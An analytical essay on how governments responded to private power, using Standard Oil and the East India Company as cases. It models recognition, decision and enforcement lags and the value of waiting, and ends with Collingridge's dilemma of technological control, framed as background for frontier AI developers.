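# Do governments lead or lag new centres of private power? Models of state response and their application to frontier AI developers

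## What private power is, and how to tell whether a government leads or lags

Private power is the ability of a group outside the state to make decisions that other people have to live with. Trading companies, churches, railways and oil refiners have all held it, and a few grew strong enough to rival the governments above them. Governments responded in different ways, some acting while the group was still weak and others waiting until restraining it had become slow and expensive. The timing has drawn new attention because a small number of companies now build the most capable AI systems, and people disagree about whether governments will act early enough to matter. History can inform that dispute only if the terms are defined carefully, because the same government can look prompt or far too late depending on what counts as power and the date from which one measures the response.

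### Power, wealth and market share

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance. Singh and Reuel (2025) start from Weber's definition in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, a study of how states and AI companies strengthen and weaken one another, but they adopt a wider one, the ability of either side to influence, constrain or enable what the other does. That definition is too wide for judging whether a government leads or lags, because almost every large company influences its government a little, so almost every government would count as late.

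A centre of private power is better defined more narrowly, as a non-state group that can make decisions binding on many people, or withhold something the state needs, and that the state cannot easily overrule. The word "easily" matters most, because a functioning state can overrule nearly anyone if it accepts the consequences, which may be years of litigation, an interrupted fuel supply, or the end of the career of the official who brings the case.

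Wealth alone does not meet this definition, because a rich person gains private power only when the money makes officials or rivals comply. Standard Oil, the refining company that John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded in Ohio in 1870, tried to gain power this way. Lamoreaux (2019), in *The Problem of Bigness*, reports that it gave $250,000 to the fund that Marcus Hanna, the Republican boss of Ohio, raised to defeat William Jennings Bryan in the 1896 presidential election. Some years earlier, when Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, sued the company, Hanna wrote to warn him that the case was "a great mistake" for a man in line for promotion. Watson continued the case and won, so the letter is evidence only of an attempt at power.

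Market power, the ability to shut out rivals or hold up prices, is also distinct. Standard's share of the American petroleum industry rose from about 4 per cent to 90 per cent during the 1870s. Lamoreaux points out that the price of refined oil fell over the same decade from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10, which people at the time attributed to new wells. They mainly feared how the company treated competitors and what its money might do in politics. Market share is a poor measure of the political threat they feared. Standard made its 1896 contribution well after its share had peaked.

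Some groups hold power that a state granted them and can in principle take back, while others build power through private acts. Lawyers for the federal government drew this distinction in the case that ended in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Co. v. United States* (1911). They argued that monopoly originally meant an exclusive right granted by a sovereign, so if the grant was void there was no monopoly. The monopolies that worried Americans came from private acts, above all from buying up competitors. The power of the British East India Company, which had its own army and tax collectors, was largely granted. But the two kinds overlap. The same lawyers blamed state laws "permitting unlimited incorporation" for making the private abuses easy, and the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *An Act to incorporate the South Improvement Company* chartered a scheme that helped Standard become dominant.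 In practice, it matters whether the government that wants the power back is the one that granted it, since Ohio, for example, could not repeal New Jersey's company law.

### What governments can do about it

A government facing such a group has roughly seven courses open to it.

- Toleration: it leaves the group alone, from approval, inattention or weakness.
- Delegation: it grants the group public powers, such as taxing or making war, usually for money or service in return.
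- Bargaining: the group gives up some conduct and gets something back, for example contracts or legal security.
- Regulation: the owners keep their assets, and the state sets rules for using them.
- Break-up: the state divides the group among successors, none of which holds the whole.
- Absorption: the state takes over the group's functions or assets, by nationalisation or close control.
- Suppression: the state ends the group's existence, by force, by prosecution or by cancelling its charter.

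Governments do not move through these in a fixed order. Singh and Reuel mainly criticise earlier writing on technology companies for treating their relationship with governments as a simple contest, when the same governments that bring antitrust suits and demand audits also hand out subsidies and protect national champions from those suits. "The government" can also mean more than one body. In the 1890s Ohio was prosecuting Standard Oil while New Jersey was loosening its incorporation law, which gave the company a new legal home. A claim about timing therefore has to specify the government and the act. A state leads if it acts before a group has established its power, and lags if it acts afterwards.

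### Three lags

Milton Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), a paper on booms and slumps, usefully divides delay into three intervals: from the need for action to recognition of the need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. *Fiscal Monetary Activism*, a later Brookings paper on whether governments should try to steer the economy, quotes this passage.

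The same division works for private power. The recognition lag is the time from a group's rise to official notice of it. The decision lag is the time from notice to a rule, and the enforcement lag is the time from the rule to a real change in the group's conduct. Any of these can be negative, since officials sometimes notice a danger, or legislate against it, before the particular group exists.

Lumen Learning's *Policy Implications of the Neoclassical Perspective* explains that months may pass before anyone recognises a recession, a delay known as the recognition lag. Statisticians can later date the recession's start from output figures, but nobody publishes the date on which a company became powerful, so historians have to choose one. Their choice can do more than any government action to determine whether the government appears to have led or lagged.

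### Standard Oil, 1870 to 1911

Rockefeller's company began on 10 January 1870 as one refiner among many. Lamoreaux puts its initial share of the industry at about 4 per cent; Jalopnik's *A Brief History Of Gasoline* puts its initial share of refining at 10 per cent. Its chance to grow came from the South Improvement Company, a plan under which the railways serving the oil region would give a chosen group of refiners rebates on their own freight and a payment on their competitors' freight. Oil producers opposed the plan so violently that it never operated. But for several months refiners outside it expected ruin, and Rockefeller used that time to buy out neighbouring refiners. According to the government's later complaint, by 1872 the combination held all but three or four of Cleveland's thirty-five or forty refineries. American Heritage's *1870s Standard Oil* equates this with about a third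 of the nation's refining.

The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* (2025) questions whether this was foul play, objecting that a scheme which never took effect cannot explain much, and that railways gave rebates to large shippers of many goods. Lamoreaux in effect replies that the threat was enough, because otherwise the Cleveland refiners would have had no reason to sell at prices they thought too low. The speed of Standard's rise is not in dispute. *The American Petroleum Industry* (Williamson, Andreano and Menezes, 1966) dates the peak of Standard's control to 1878 and puts its share of refining capacity in 1880 at 90 to 95 per cent.

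States began to sue in the early 1880s. Ohio law barred corporations from holding stock in other companies, so Standard's lawyers devised the trust. In January 1882 the shareholders of some forty companies handed their stock to nine trustees, who ran the companies together. Other industries copied the device, and "trust" became the general word for big business. More than a dozen states passed antitrust laws before 1890, but these applied only to business within a state's borders, as the National Archives' *Sherman Anti-Trust Act (1890)* notes. The federal government took notice late in the decade. President Grover Cleveland told Congress that corporations were "fast becoming the people's masters", in a message reproduced in the encyclopedia entry *Sherman Anti-Trust Act*, and both parties put vague antimonopoly planks in their 1888 platforms, according to EBSCO. The Sherman Act, which outlawed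 combinations in restraint of trade between the states, became law on 2 July 1890. It had passed 51 to 1 in the Senate and 242 to 0 in the House, according to DocsTeach's *Sherman Antitrust Act*.

At first, very little happened to Standard Oil under the new law. The first serious setback came from Watson's suit in Ohio, where the state's supreme court declared the trust agreement void on 2 March 1892. The court could have revoked the company's charter but instead ordered it to leave the trust. The trustees formally dissolved the trust, but the federal complaint, as the U.S. Supreme Court later summarised it, alleged that they had merely moved the stock of 64 of their 84 companies into the remaining 20, which the same men and their families controlled. In 1899 they combined the companies under a New Jersey holding company. The federal government sued on 15 November 1906 and won a decree in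 1909, which the Supreme Court upheld on 15 May 1911.

Constitutional law caused part of the delay. Lamoreaux explains that once the federal government took over a field under its power over interstate commerce, the states lost their own authority there, and that federal judges were wary of taking away the states' control of corporations. In 1911 the Supreme Court avoided this problem with the "rule of reason", which prohibited combinations built to exclude others from the trade but allowed size alone.

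On one reasonable set of dates, the federal recognition lag was ten years (1878 to 1888), the decision lag only two, and the enforcement lag twenty-one.

Congress passed the Sherman Act before many combinations had formed. About 1,800 firms later disappeared into nearly 160 combinations in the merger wave of 1896 to 1904. The Northern Securities Company, a railway combination, was formed in 1901, a decade after legislators had recognised the danger and outlawed it. But according to Milestone Documents' *Sherman Antitrust Act*, nobody seriously enforced the Act until President Theodore Roosevelt used it against Northern Securities. The government therefore led in recognising the danger and deciding to act, but lagged in enforcing the law.

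### Moving the clock

Other dates are just as defensible, and they give very different answers.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Founding of Standard Oil, January 1870 | Sherman Act, July 1890 | 20½ years |
| Peak of control, 1878 | Sherman Act, July 1890 | about 12 years |
| Trust agreement, January 1882 | Sherman Act, July 1890 | 8½ years |
| Trust agreement, January 1882 | Ohio judgment, March 1892 | about 10 years |
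| New Jersey holding company, January 1899 | Federal suit, November 1906 | nearly 8 years |
| Peak of control, 1878 | Deadline for dissolution, December 1911 | about 33 years |
| Northern Securities Company, 1901 | Sherman Act, July 1890 | minus 11 years |

The founding date is the worst starting point for judging whether the government lagged. A firm with 4 or 10 per cent of a crowded industry could not bind anyone, and a government that moved against it then would have been punishing it for ambition. The peak in 1878 fits the definition of private power much better. The year 1872 is also defensible if we consider only the refiners of Cleveland.

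The end point is harder to date. If a formal order is enough, it could be 1892, but Standard's conduct hardly changed that year. Whether it changed in 1911 is debatable. The decree in *U.S. v. Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey* (1911), from the U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, let the parent company hand its subsidiaries' shares to its own shareholders, so the same people owned the separated companies. Rockefeller's fortune rose from about $300 million to more than $900 million by the end of 1913, which the Cato Institute treats as a sign that the remedy failed. Yet its article also contains the best evidence that the breakup did change Standard's conduct. Head office had dismissed as "foolhardy" a plan to build plants for thermal cracking, a process that more than doubled the gasoline from a barrel of crude. Standard Oil of Indiana went ahead only after it became independent,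 which suggests that the breakup shifted control over at least one large decision.

The court's timetable is also relevant to the definition of private power, because it shows that the state still could not easily overrule Standard Oil forty-one years after the company was founded. The original decree gave the companies thirty days to separate and barred them from interstate trade until they did. The Supreme Court extended the period to at least six months from 21 June 1911 and lifted the bar, because a halt in the oil trade might seriously injure the public.

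By then Standard's market share had been shrinking for a long time. Williamson and colleagues trace its share of refining capacity down to about 75 per cent in 1884, back up to 82 per cent in 1899, then down to 70 per cent in 1906 and 64 per cent in 1911. They give mostly geological and commercial reasons for the decline. New fields opened in Ohio, Texas, Oklahoma and California faster than Standard could tie them up, and setting up a refinery beside a new field cost little. This evidence gives some support to the view that the government arrived after the market had begun to solve the problem, but 64 per cent is still a dominant share, and the state contributed to the decline. One reason historians give for Standard's decision to stay largely out of the Texas fields is an antitrust action that Texas had brought against its affiliate there.

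### Why the record misleads

Standard Oil is a famous case because it grew. Groups that a government crushes early leave few records, which can make governments seem to lag more often than they do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred groups set out to rival the state, and that officials stop sixty while they are small and confront forty too late. If historians write about every late case but only one early case in ten, a reader will find forty-six groups, forty of which the state confronted too late. The reader would conclude that governments lag in 87 per cent of cases, when the true rate is 40 per cent.

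The solution is to fix the list of groups at an early date and follow all of them, including those that fail. Lamoreaux's 160 combinations come close to such a list, and they look less alarming than Standard Oil alone, since on a conservative estimate about a third began with more than 70 per cent of their market. But the list starts at merger, so it omits any combination whose promoters gave up because of the Sherman Act, and those are the cases in which an early rule would have worked. The opposite error is also possible, because a government that crushes a harmless group can claim that it foresaw a danger, and nobody can show that it was wrong.

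Hindsight distorts our judgement of individual cases. Because we know that Standard reached a 90 per cent share, the events of 1872 look like an obvious warning. An official at the time would have seen an industry full of new entrants, with no technical barrier to entry, in which the refiners' latest attempt to fix prices had just collapsed. Rockefeller called such agreements "ropes of sand". Hindsight can also make the suit of 1906 look pointless, because we know that gasoline was about to overtake kerosene and that new firms would profit from it. Yet in 1899 kerosene still made up two-thirds of the value of refinery output. It is fairer to judge officials by what they could have known at the time, and a dated warning such as Cleveland's is better evidence of that than any later narrative.

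### When waiting is the right decision

A late response is not necessarily a mistake. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* credits the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) with the first proof that when a decision is hard to reverse, waiting for more information has a value of its own. A small model shows how this applies to private power. Let a rule cost K to make now, and let p be the probability that the group turns out to be dangerous. If the government waits, it finds out which, and pays for a rule only if it needs one. Against that, a dangerous group does harm h in the meantime, and a rule against it later costs K′. Waiting is better when

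K > p(h + K′).

Suppose K = 10, p = 0.3 and h = 10. If the later rule costs no more than the early one, the right-hand side is 6 and the government should wait. If the group uses the time to entrench itself, so that K′ rises to 30, the right-hand side is 12 and the government should act at once, even though the danger is no more likely.

Fagan and Khan, in a paper on the timing of legal rules, report four conditions that favour delay: the cost of lawmaking is sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the value of the rule is growing with time, and its immediate benefits are small. The oil industry of 1880 met some of them. Prices were falling, so consumers stood to gain little from a quick rule, and nobody yet knew where the next fields would be. But the conditions leave out how the group itself uses the delay, which the model includes in K′, and here the record counts against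 delay. The trust of 1882 took in about forty companies. The suit of 1906 named some seventy, and the trial record ran to twenty-three volumes. The federal lawyers saw a similar danger in the law itself. They warned that if the Act reached only unlawful methods, a company that had stopped using them before anyone sued would be "beyond the reach of the law".

So the delay before 1890 is easier to defend than the sixteen-year delay between the Act and the suit. The main uncertainty in the second period was whether the statute applied to state-chartered corporations at all, and resolving that required a test case rather than more waiting.

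A government can also put off detailed decisions by writing a looser rule. In *Real Options Theory for Law Makers*, Obidzinski and Deffains (2006) treat imprecision as a form of flexibility and find that the more precise a rule is, the more a legislature gains by waiting before it commits. It can therefore make sense to pass a vague rule early and a detailed one later. American antitrust law developed in roughly that order. The Sherman Act of 1890 did not define its own terms, and Justice Stone thought this vagueness was "perhaps not uncalculated" (quoted in Voteview's *The Sherman Anti-Trust Act of 1890*). The courts took twenty-one years to settle what the Act meant for the company that had provoked it, and specific prohibitions followed only in the Clayton Act of 1914.

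## Chartered companies: governments that created the power they later took back

A chartered company was a group of private investors holding a written grant from a ruler, usually a monopoly of trade with a distant region together with powers that today belong to states, such as making war, minting coins and trying criminals. The British government took over the English East India Company's territories in 1858, 258 years after a royal charter created the Company. It took this long even though rulers knew what powers they had granted. That knowledge should have made chartered companies easier for governments to deal with than Standard Oil, which grew powerful mostly through private acts, so American officials had to notice its power, find a law that fitted it and then go to court.

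### The delegation model

Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, explain fully why rulers lent out such powers, and Thomson (1994), in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns*, describes the trouble that followed. Together they provide the basis for a six-step model.

1. A government wants something, such as a share of Asian trade, that it cannot pay for or administer itself.
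2. It lends public powers to private investors, who bear the cost in return for a monopoly.
3. It loses sight of how the company uses those powers.
4. The company acquires revenue and armed force that do not come from the government.
5. A crisis exposes how little control the government has left.
6. The government recovers the powers in stages.

There is good evidence that governments delegated because they were poor. Phillips and Sharman point out that no large state had a permanent public debt until England set one up in 1694, and that the Spanish Crown had left the conquest of the Americas to adventurers who armed and financed themselves. A company was more useful than a band of adventurers because its capital stayed in the business after a failed voyage and its trade could pay for its warships. The powers that governments granted also grew. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening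 and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, writes that the East India Company could from the start fight with the Crown's ships and make its own laws, provided they were not "repugnant to the Laws of England". By 1661 it could raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers, and from 1677 it could mint money.

Phillips and Sharman describe several kings who tried to get the benefits of a chartered company while supervising it closely, and failed. French kings promised investors control of the management, security for their capital and the right to sell their shares, then broke every promise. The shares became so unattractive that nobles who owed fines could settle them by buying some. The Danish company never had enough capital and soon depended on its king. Portugal's Brazil Company raised money from Jewish converts by threatening them with the Inquisition, and paid one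 dividend before it closed. If Phillips and Sharman are right that these ventures failed because the rulers would not give up control, then the English and Dutch governments gave up some because few people would have invested otherwise.

The government only partly lost sight of the Company. A letter from London to India and its reply took about ten months, long enough for the Company's officials to start a war and make peace. But ministers also knew about some of the Company's actions and chose not to stop them. Rulers could profit from a company's violence and disclaim it when it became embarrassing. In 1622 the Company helped Persian forces take Hormuz from Portugal, with which England was at peace. Thomson writes that the government had to decide whether this was piracy, and that the Company received control of the Persian trade after paying the king and the lord high admiral £10,000 each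 as their share of the prizes.

A company's independent revenue and force probably matter most to how soon a government takes back its power. James I licensed the Virginia Company in 1606, and the Crown ended its patent only eighteen years later, in 1624. The company's leaders had been preparing a more liberal government for the colony than England had, and its members had voted down the king's candidates for treasurer. But it had nothing like the army and tax revenue that the East India Company later acquired. Two companies are too few to prove the point, and James had a personal quarrel with the Virginia leaders that no king seems to have had with the East India Company's directors.

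### How the Company came to rule Bengal

People in England saw the danger early. In 1683 and 1684 the Company was in court against Thomas Sandys, who had tried to trade with the East without its licence. His lawyers objected that its powers made it "a sort of republic for the management of trade". The court found for the Company, but on the ground that power over trade, war and peace belonged to the king. In 1689, however, the directors wrote to their council in Bombay that revenue "must make us a nation in India", since without it they were only a number of traders with a royal charter.

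In 1756 the nawab of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, attacked the East India Company's fort at Calcutta. Robert Clive recaptured the town in January 1757 and won the battle of Plassey in June, which gave the Company military control of the province. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes. According to Srivastava, it now taxed 10 million people, twice the population of England.

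Parliament could amend an English charter, but the tax right (*diwani*) came from another sovereign, which complicates the idea that a government can simply take back what it gave. Thomson counts four foundations for the Company's authority in India. It held Bombay from the English Crown and Madras from Indian rulers in return for revenue. In the Carnatic, in the south-east, it governed in fact while Indian princes kept the title, and it had conquered Bengal. Bombay was the only one of these places where London had plainly granted the Company its authority.

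By this time the Company could also withhold things the British state needed. Pondichéry, the main French base in India, fell in 1761, largely to the king's forces. The Company's governor at Madras demanded it as Company property, but the army and navy officers on the spot refused. The Company then threatened to stop subsistence for the king's troops or the French prisoners, and the government gave in. In 1769 the Crown asked for a vote on the Company's governing councils in India. The directors refused and offered the Crown's officer only a part in discussions of war and peace where royal forces were involved.

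The House of Commons opened an inquiry in 1766. Supporters of the state's claim argued that a subject could acquire sovereignty over a territory only for the nation, not for himself. The Company replied that it claimed no sovereignty, because it held Bengal as a tax farm from the Mughal emperor and paid him rent. Parliament set the question aside in 1767 under an agreement that let the Company keep the revenues in return for £400,000 a year. In 1769 Clive contradicted the Company's defence when he told Parliament that it "are at this time sovereigns of a rich, populous, fruitful country" with an army of fifty thousand men. He put its annual receipts at five to six million pounds, which means the state had accepted roughly 7 or 8 per cent of them.

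### The settlement of 1773

The Company soon could not keep up the payments. Srivastava blames corruption, the cost of its wars and the loss of its American tea trade to Dutch smugglers. It needed a loan, which Srivastava puts at £1.5 million and Thomson at £1.4 million. The prime minister, Lord North, audited the Company and offered the money on condition that the state appoint a governor-general in India.

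Parliament at first seemed ready to go much further. The Commons passed by a wide margin a motion that territory acquired by subjects belonged to the Crown, and a further resolution of 1773 stated that the Company's military and civil powers "of right belong to the State". The directors said they would rather forgo the loan than accept the terms. They fought hardest over appointments, because letters to and from London took so long that officeholders in Calcutta would in practice decide on war and peace.

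The Act of 1773 was much milder than the resolutions. North dropped the question of who owned Bengal and left the Company's trade monopoly alone. The first governor-general was Warren Hastings, already a Company governor, and the Company kept appointing the councils at Madras and Bombay. Parliament cleared Clive, whose fortune it had been investigating.

Srivastava attributes this outcome partly to the Company's connections in Parliament. The Company's allies had not stopped the Commons from passing non-binding resolutions, but they seem to have had more effect once North needed a statute. How they did it is less clear. Thomson notes that members of Parliament took bribes from the trading companies but doubts that anyone can tell how far this influenced votes on their charters. Some defended the Company on principle, including Edmund Burke, later a fierce critic, who worried during the inquiry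 of the 1760s that ministers were infringing its chartered rights.

North also had reason to treat the Company gently, since Indian revenue reached Britain mainly through its monopoly. Even a minister with no friends in the Company would have hesitated to damage it. The settlement may therefore owe less to capture, in which officials are steered towards the interests of the group they govern, than to structural dependence, the state's need for what the Company supplied.

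### Hastings and the Act of 1784

The next crisis was over whether the Company would obey Parliament. In June 1782 Parliament called on the directors to remove Hastings for imprisoning the raja of Benares. They agreed in August but changed their minds in October, saying it would be wrong to dismiss a successful governor during a war with the Marathas, a powerful Indian confederacy. After an attempt to legislate failed in 1783, Parliament passed Pitt's India Act in 1784. The Act created a board of six commissioners with authority over all of the Company's civil and military government. The Company kept control of its commerce, and the government's orders went to India in the Company's name.

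This was the largest single transfer of power in the Company's history, though officials in India were slow to admit it. In July 1785 the council in Bengal assured a Maratha ruler that the new Act did not weaken the Company's actual authority. The Act also prohibited schemes of conquest, but the Company fought the southern state of Mysore in 1789–92 and again in 1798–99. Because the board now approved the Company's political decisions, it would be unfair to count these wars simply as defiance.

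Burke opened an impeachment inquiry against Hastings in February 1786, and the trial ran before the House of Lords from 1788 to 1795. Its main constitutional question was whether delegated power could become the holder's own. The judgment against Sandys had suggested that it could, ending with the remark that long possession "will in time give a right". Hastings similarly argued that the Company's rights over Benares rested on "the law, custom, and usage of the Mogul empire", not on any British statute. Burke replied that no legitimate government can delegate absolute power, so the Company had remained subordinate whatever it had conquered.

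The Lords acquitted Hastings. The historian William Dalrymple, quoted by Srivastava, argues that the trial still prepared the way for further regulation by publicising the Company's corruption and violence. It may have, but it cannot explain the Act of 1784, which came before it, and the next large restriction came eighteen years after the acquittal. The directors behaved as if little was at stake. Their minutes do not mention the Commons' vote to impeach, and they hired no lawyers until the trial began.

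### Lead or lag?

Britain took back the rest of the Company's power over most of the nineteenth century. In 1813 Parliament renewed the Company's charter but limited its monopoly to tea and the China trade. The same act wrote into law for the first time the "undoubted sovereignty of the crown" over the Company's territories. In 1833 Parliament ended the monopoly and told the Company to wind up its trade, leaving it only to govern India on Britain's behalf. After the Indian revolt of 1857 the government ruled India directly, and the Company ceased to exist in 1874.

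The most defensible start date for the Company's power over a large population is 1765, when the right to collect taxes gave it an income from ruling. It had already gained control of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey eight years earlier.

| Date | Event | Place in the model | Lead or lag, measured from 1765 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | Royal charter | Grant of powers | Lead: limits on the Company's laws came before it ruled anyone |
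| 1757 | Victory at Plassey | Independent force | Lag: no new control from London |
| 1765 | Right to tax Bengal | Independent revenue | Lag: no new control from London |
| 1767 | Annual payment of £400,000 | Bargain over the revenue | Lag of 2 years |
| 1773 | Loan and Act | Crisis and first recovery | Lag of 8 years |
| 1784 | Board over civil and military government | Recovery of political control | Lag of 19 years |
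| 1813 | Crown's sovereignty in statute | Recovery of legal title | Lag of 48 years |
| 1833 | End of trading | Separation of rule from commerce | Lag of 68 years |
| 1858 | Crown rule | Absorption | Lag of 93 years |
| 1874 | Dissolution | End of the Company | Lag of 109 years |

The later dates make the government look slower than it was, because ministers could direct the Company's political conduct from 1784. The change in 1858 affected who employed the administrators more than who gave them orders. If enforcement began in 1784, the recognition lag was about one year (1765 to 1766), the decision lag seven (1766 to 1773), and the enforcement lag eleven (1773 to 1784). If enforcement required the end of Company government, the last figure rises to eighty-five.

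Either way, Parliament noticed the Company's power much faster than the federal government noticed Standard Oil's, which took about ten years on comparable dates. Thomson's account suggests that this was because the government had spent heavily on the Company's wars in the middle of the century and wanted some of the money back. Early recognition did not protect the people of Bengal, because Parliament's first response was to claim a share of their taxes.

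The restrictions of 1813 suggest that having to renew a company's charter gives a government another advantage over it. Free traders had attacked the monopoly since the seventeenth century, and the renewal let them press their case without waiting for a scandal. Standard Oil's privileges had no equivalent date for review.

### Did the Company provoke the state by claiming to be sovereign?

The usual explanation for Parliament's intervention is that the Company governed badly and ran out of money. Phillips and Sharman refer to its "early ineptitude as rulers" and to scandals such as the Bengal famine, which led to what they call creeping nationalisation. Srivastava accepts that misrule mattered, but in a shorter account for ProMarket she argues that Parliament also intervened because the Company had come to believe it held sovereignty in its own right, a claim the state could not tolerate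 from a body based in London.

Her evidence comes from the records of all 16,740 meetings that the Company's directors and shareholders held between 1678 and 1795, which the British Library had only recently allowed researchers to photograph. She read for claims about the Company's "rights" because the term "sovereignty" was not yet well established, and counted a discussion when the Company's sovereignty was on the agenda. Between 1750 and 1775, such discussions became more frequent around peace agreements with the French and the Dutch, increased again after the Company gained the Bengal taxes, and peaked with the Act of 1773.

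Srivastava calls the mechanism "war awakens sovereigns". A company that negotiates a peace has to state what territory it holds and by what authority, and through repeated negotiations its officers come to think of that authority as their own. She cites the wording of the Company's petitions in support. In 1698, when Parliament was about to license a rival, the directors defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances". In the dispute of the early 1770s they spoke only of rights, which she takes as a sign that they no longer thought of their powers as a favour from the Crown.

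The large number of meetings makes the central finding look more quantitative than it is. The published count covers only twenty-six of the 118 years. The claim that the Company's idea of itself changed over the whole period rests on Srivastava's reading of particular letters and petitions, and some of these fit the claim poorly. The directors wrote of wanting to be "a nation in India" in 1689, long before Plassey. A 1783 petition that Srivastava also quotes still uses the older vocabulary in its complaint that Parliament was stripping the Company of its "rights and privileges".

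"Rights" is also an ambiguous term to search for, because a merchant defending ordinary property would use it too. More seriously, if talk of sovereign rights peaked in 1773, when Parliament was trying to take powers away, it may have been as much a response to the state's action as a reason for it. Minutes of Company meetings are excellent evidence of what the directors thought but much weaker evidence of why ministers acted, for which Srivastava relies mostly on parliamentary speeches and other historians' work.

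The sequence of events helps to separate the two explanations. In 1767 the Company was claiming all of Bengal's territorial revenue and could still pay for the privilege, so Parliament took £400,000 a year and left it in control. Clive's boast of 1769 brought no new law either. Parliament imposed a governor-general only after the payments failed, which supports the insolvency explanation. But insolvency cannot be the whole explanation, since the Company had borrowed from the government before without accepting oversight in return. By 1772 it had a country to govern, and the loan raised the question of who was responsible for that country. The Act of 1784 fits Srivastava's account better, because its immediate background was the directors' refusal to dismiss an official whom Parliament wanted removed. But that disobedience would have been enough to provoke Parliament whether or not the directors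 had a theory of their own sovereignty.

So the lack of money largely explains when Parliament first took control, and the dispute over authority helps explain what Parliament asked for. In the delegation model, then, a government may let a company's growing sense of independence go unpunished for years if the company keeps paying.

### Did governments plan to end private violence?

Thomson and the two later authors together cover most of the European companies, but they disagree about why governments stopped delegating the power to make war. Thomson treats the companies alongside mercenaries, pirates and privateers (private ships that a government licensed to attack its enemies). European rulers had used such groups for centuries but gave up most of them during the nineteenth century. Thomson argues that this happened because governments began to hold one another responsible for violence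 by their subjects. A state could not claim to be neutral in a war while its citizens fought in it, and it could not easily sign a treaty about territory when nobody knew whether the state or a company owned it.

In India, British negotiators evaded that last question in several peace treaties. Lord Cornwallis complained in 1786 that the confusion over sovereignty complicated all negotiations with foreign nations. France and the Netherlands did not acknowledge British sovereignty there until 1814, the year after Parliament had asserted the Crown's title. The Hudson's Bay Company, which governed a vast area of what is now Canada, is stronger evidence for Thomson's argument. The British government left it alone for most of two centuries because the land seemed worthless. Charles II had asked only for two elks and two black beavers whenever he or his heirs visited. The company never acquired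 a territory like Bengal or suffered a major insolvency. But in the 1860s the government feared that the United States would expand into the territory, and in 1870 the company surrendered its powers of government for £300,000 and a share of the land.

Phillips and Sharman put more weight on cost and capacity. Their book, *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), argues that chartered companies, which they call company-states, drove European expansion from the seventeenth century, and their article explains why the arrangement stopped working. Trading from fortified ports could make a profit, but ruling millions of people and fighting large land wars usually could not. The Dutch East India Company spent more on administering its territories than it earned from trade for most of the eighteenth century, and was bankrupt by 1800. Meanwhile, European governments learned to rule at a distance through salaried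 officials chosen by competitive examination. Their navies also cleared the seas of pirates, so merchants had less need of their own guns.

Thomson argues that the state's monopoly of force abroad was the unintended result of many separate decisions. European powers abolished privateering in 1856 through a bargain in which Britain gave up its claim to seize enemy goods from neutral ships. They restrained mercenaries one country at a time, through neutrality laws. Nobody prohibited chartered companies as such. Some went bankrupt, some merged, governments took over others, and the Hudson's Bay Company became an ordinary business. Thomson also finds it remarkable how little governments feared the growth of private power and how long they resisted calls to take charge of the companies' possessions.

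Distance may explain this calm. Early in the nineteenth century Parliament observed that a body as rich as the East India Company would threaten the stability of the state if its wealth were closer. The people most subject to the Company's power lived in India and had no votes in Britain. The delegation model leaves out distance, but distance may be one reason the government took so long to take back the Company's power after Parliament had recognised the problem.

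Thomson disagrees with Phillips and Sharman about whether governments' aims or their capabilities changed. Thomson argues that a stronger state can control more things, but that we cannot tell from its strength which things it will choose to control. This objection is fair and applies to 1784, when the British government claimed political control over India although letters took as long as ever and it still had to govern through the Company's staff. But Thomson's claim that the pressure came from other states and not from domestic politics does not fit the East India Company very well. The Company had already lost much of its independence before the diplomats settled the matter of title, because of missed annual payments, a disobedient board of directors and a campaign by free traders.

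The strongest evidence for Phillips and Sharman's argument comes from later in the nineteenth century. Governments that wanted colonies cheaply chartered new companies for Africa, Southeast Asia and the South Pacific, sometimes copying the old charters word for word. The German companies in Africa and New Guinea and the British East Africa Company failed within a few years, and their territories became ordinary colonies. The British South Africa Company survived longer but lost money. If the Hastings trial and the Act of 1858 had persuaded European rulers that private sovereignty was wrong in principle, they would hardly have returned to it within a generation.

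## Why rules usually follow a crisis

Britain was slow to control the East India Company partly because the Company had allies in Parliament and the state needed its revenue. Several theories predict that governments will act late even where neither obstacle exists, because officials know too little or are occupied with other issues, or because lawmaking is slow. The theories imply different remedies, since a faster legislature will not help much if officials know too little, nor will more research if their attention is elsewhere.

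### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the best-known argument from ignorance in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He called it a dilemma but never set it out formally, so Croy (1996) reconstructs it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. A slightly fuller version of that reconstruction follows.

1. A society can avoid a technology's harms only if it knows about them and is able to change the technology.
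2. Early in the technology's life change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it.
3. Later the harms are apparent, but change has become costly and slow.
4. Every technology is either early or late in its life.
5. So control either fails for lack of knowledge or comes slowly and at great cost.

Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Those harms are now easy to see, but it is very hard to change how people build and use cars.

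The third premise can hold even when nobody obstructs the government. Collingridge thought technologies become entrenched because they come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that tests the dilemma against some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, adds the political reason that interest groups have formed around a technology by the time its harm is visible. The difference matters for private power because a legislature that outvotes an interest group still cannot legislate away the country's need for a product such as fuel.

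The second premise is stronger than it looks. The earlier model of waiting assumes that officials can estimate the probability that a group will turn out to be dangerous, but Collingridge denied that they could do this for a new technology. He advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features he warned against, which include long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle.

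Croy objects that keeping a decision correctable costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could have foreseen air pollution from cars, nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring it either. The objection seems decisive against the strict version of Collingridge's argument, in which early foresight is impossible, but not against a weaker version in which early forecasts are merely poor.

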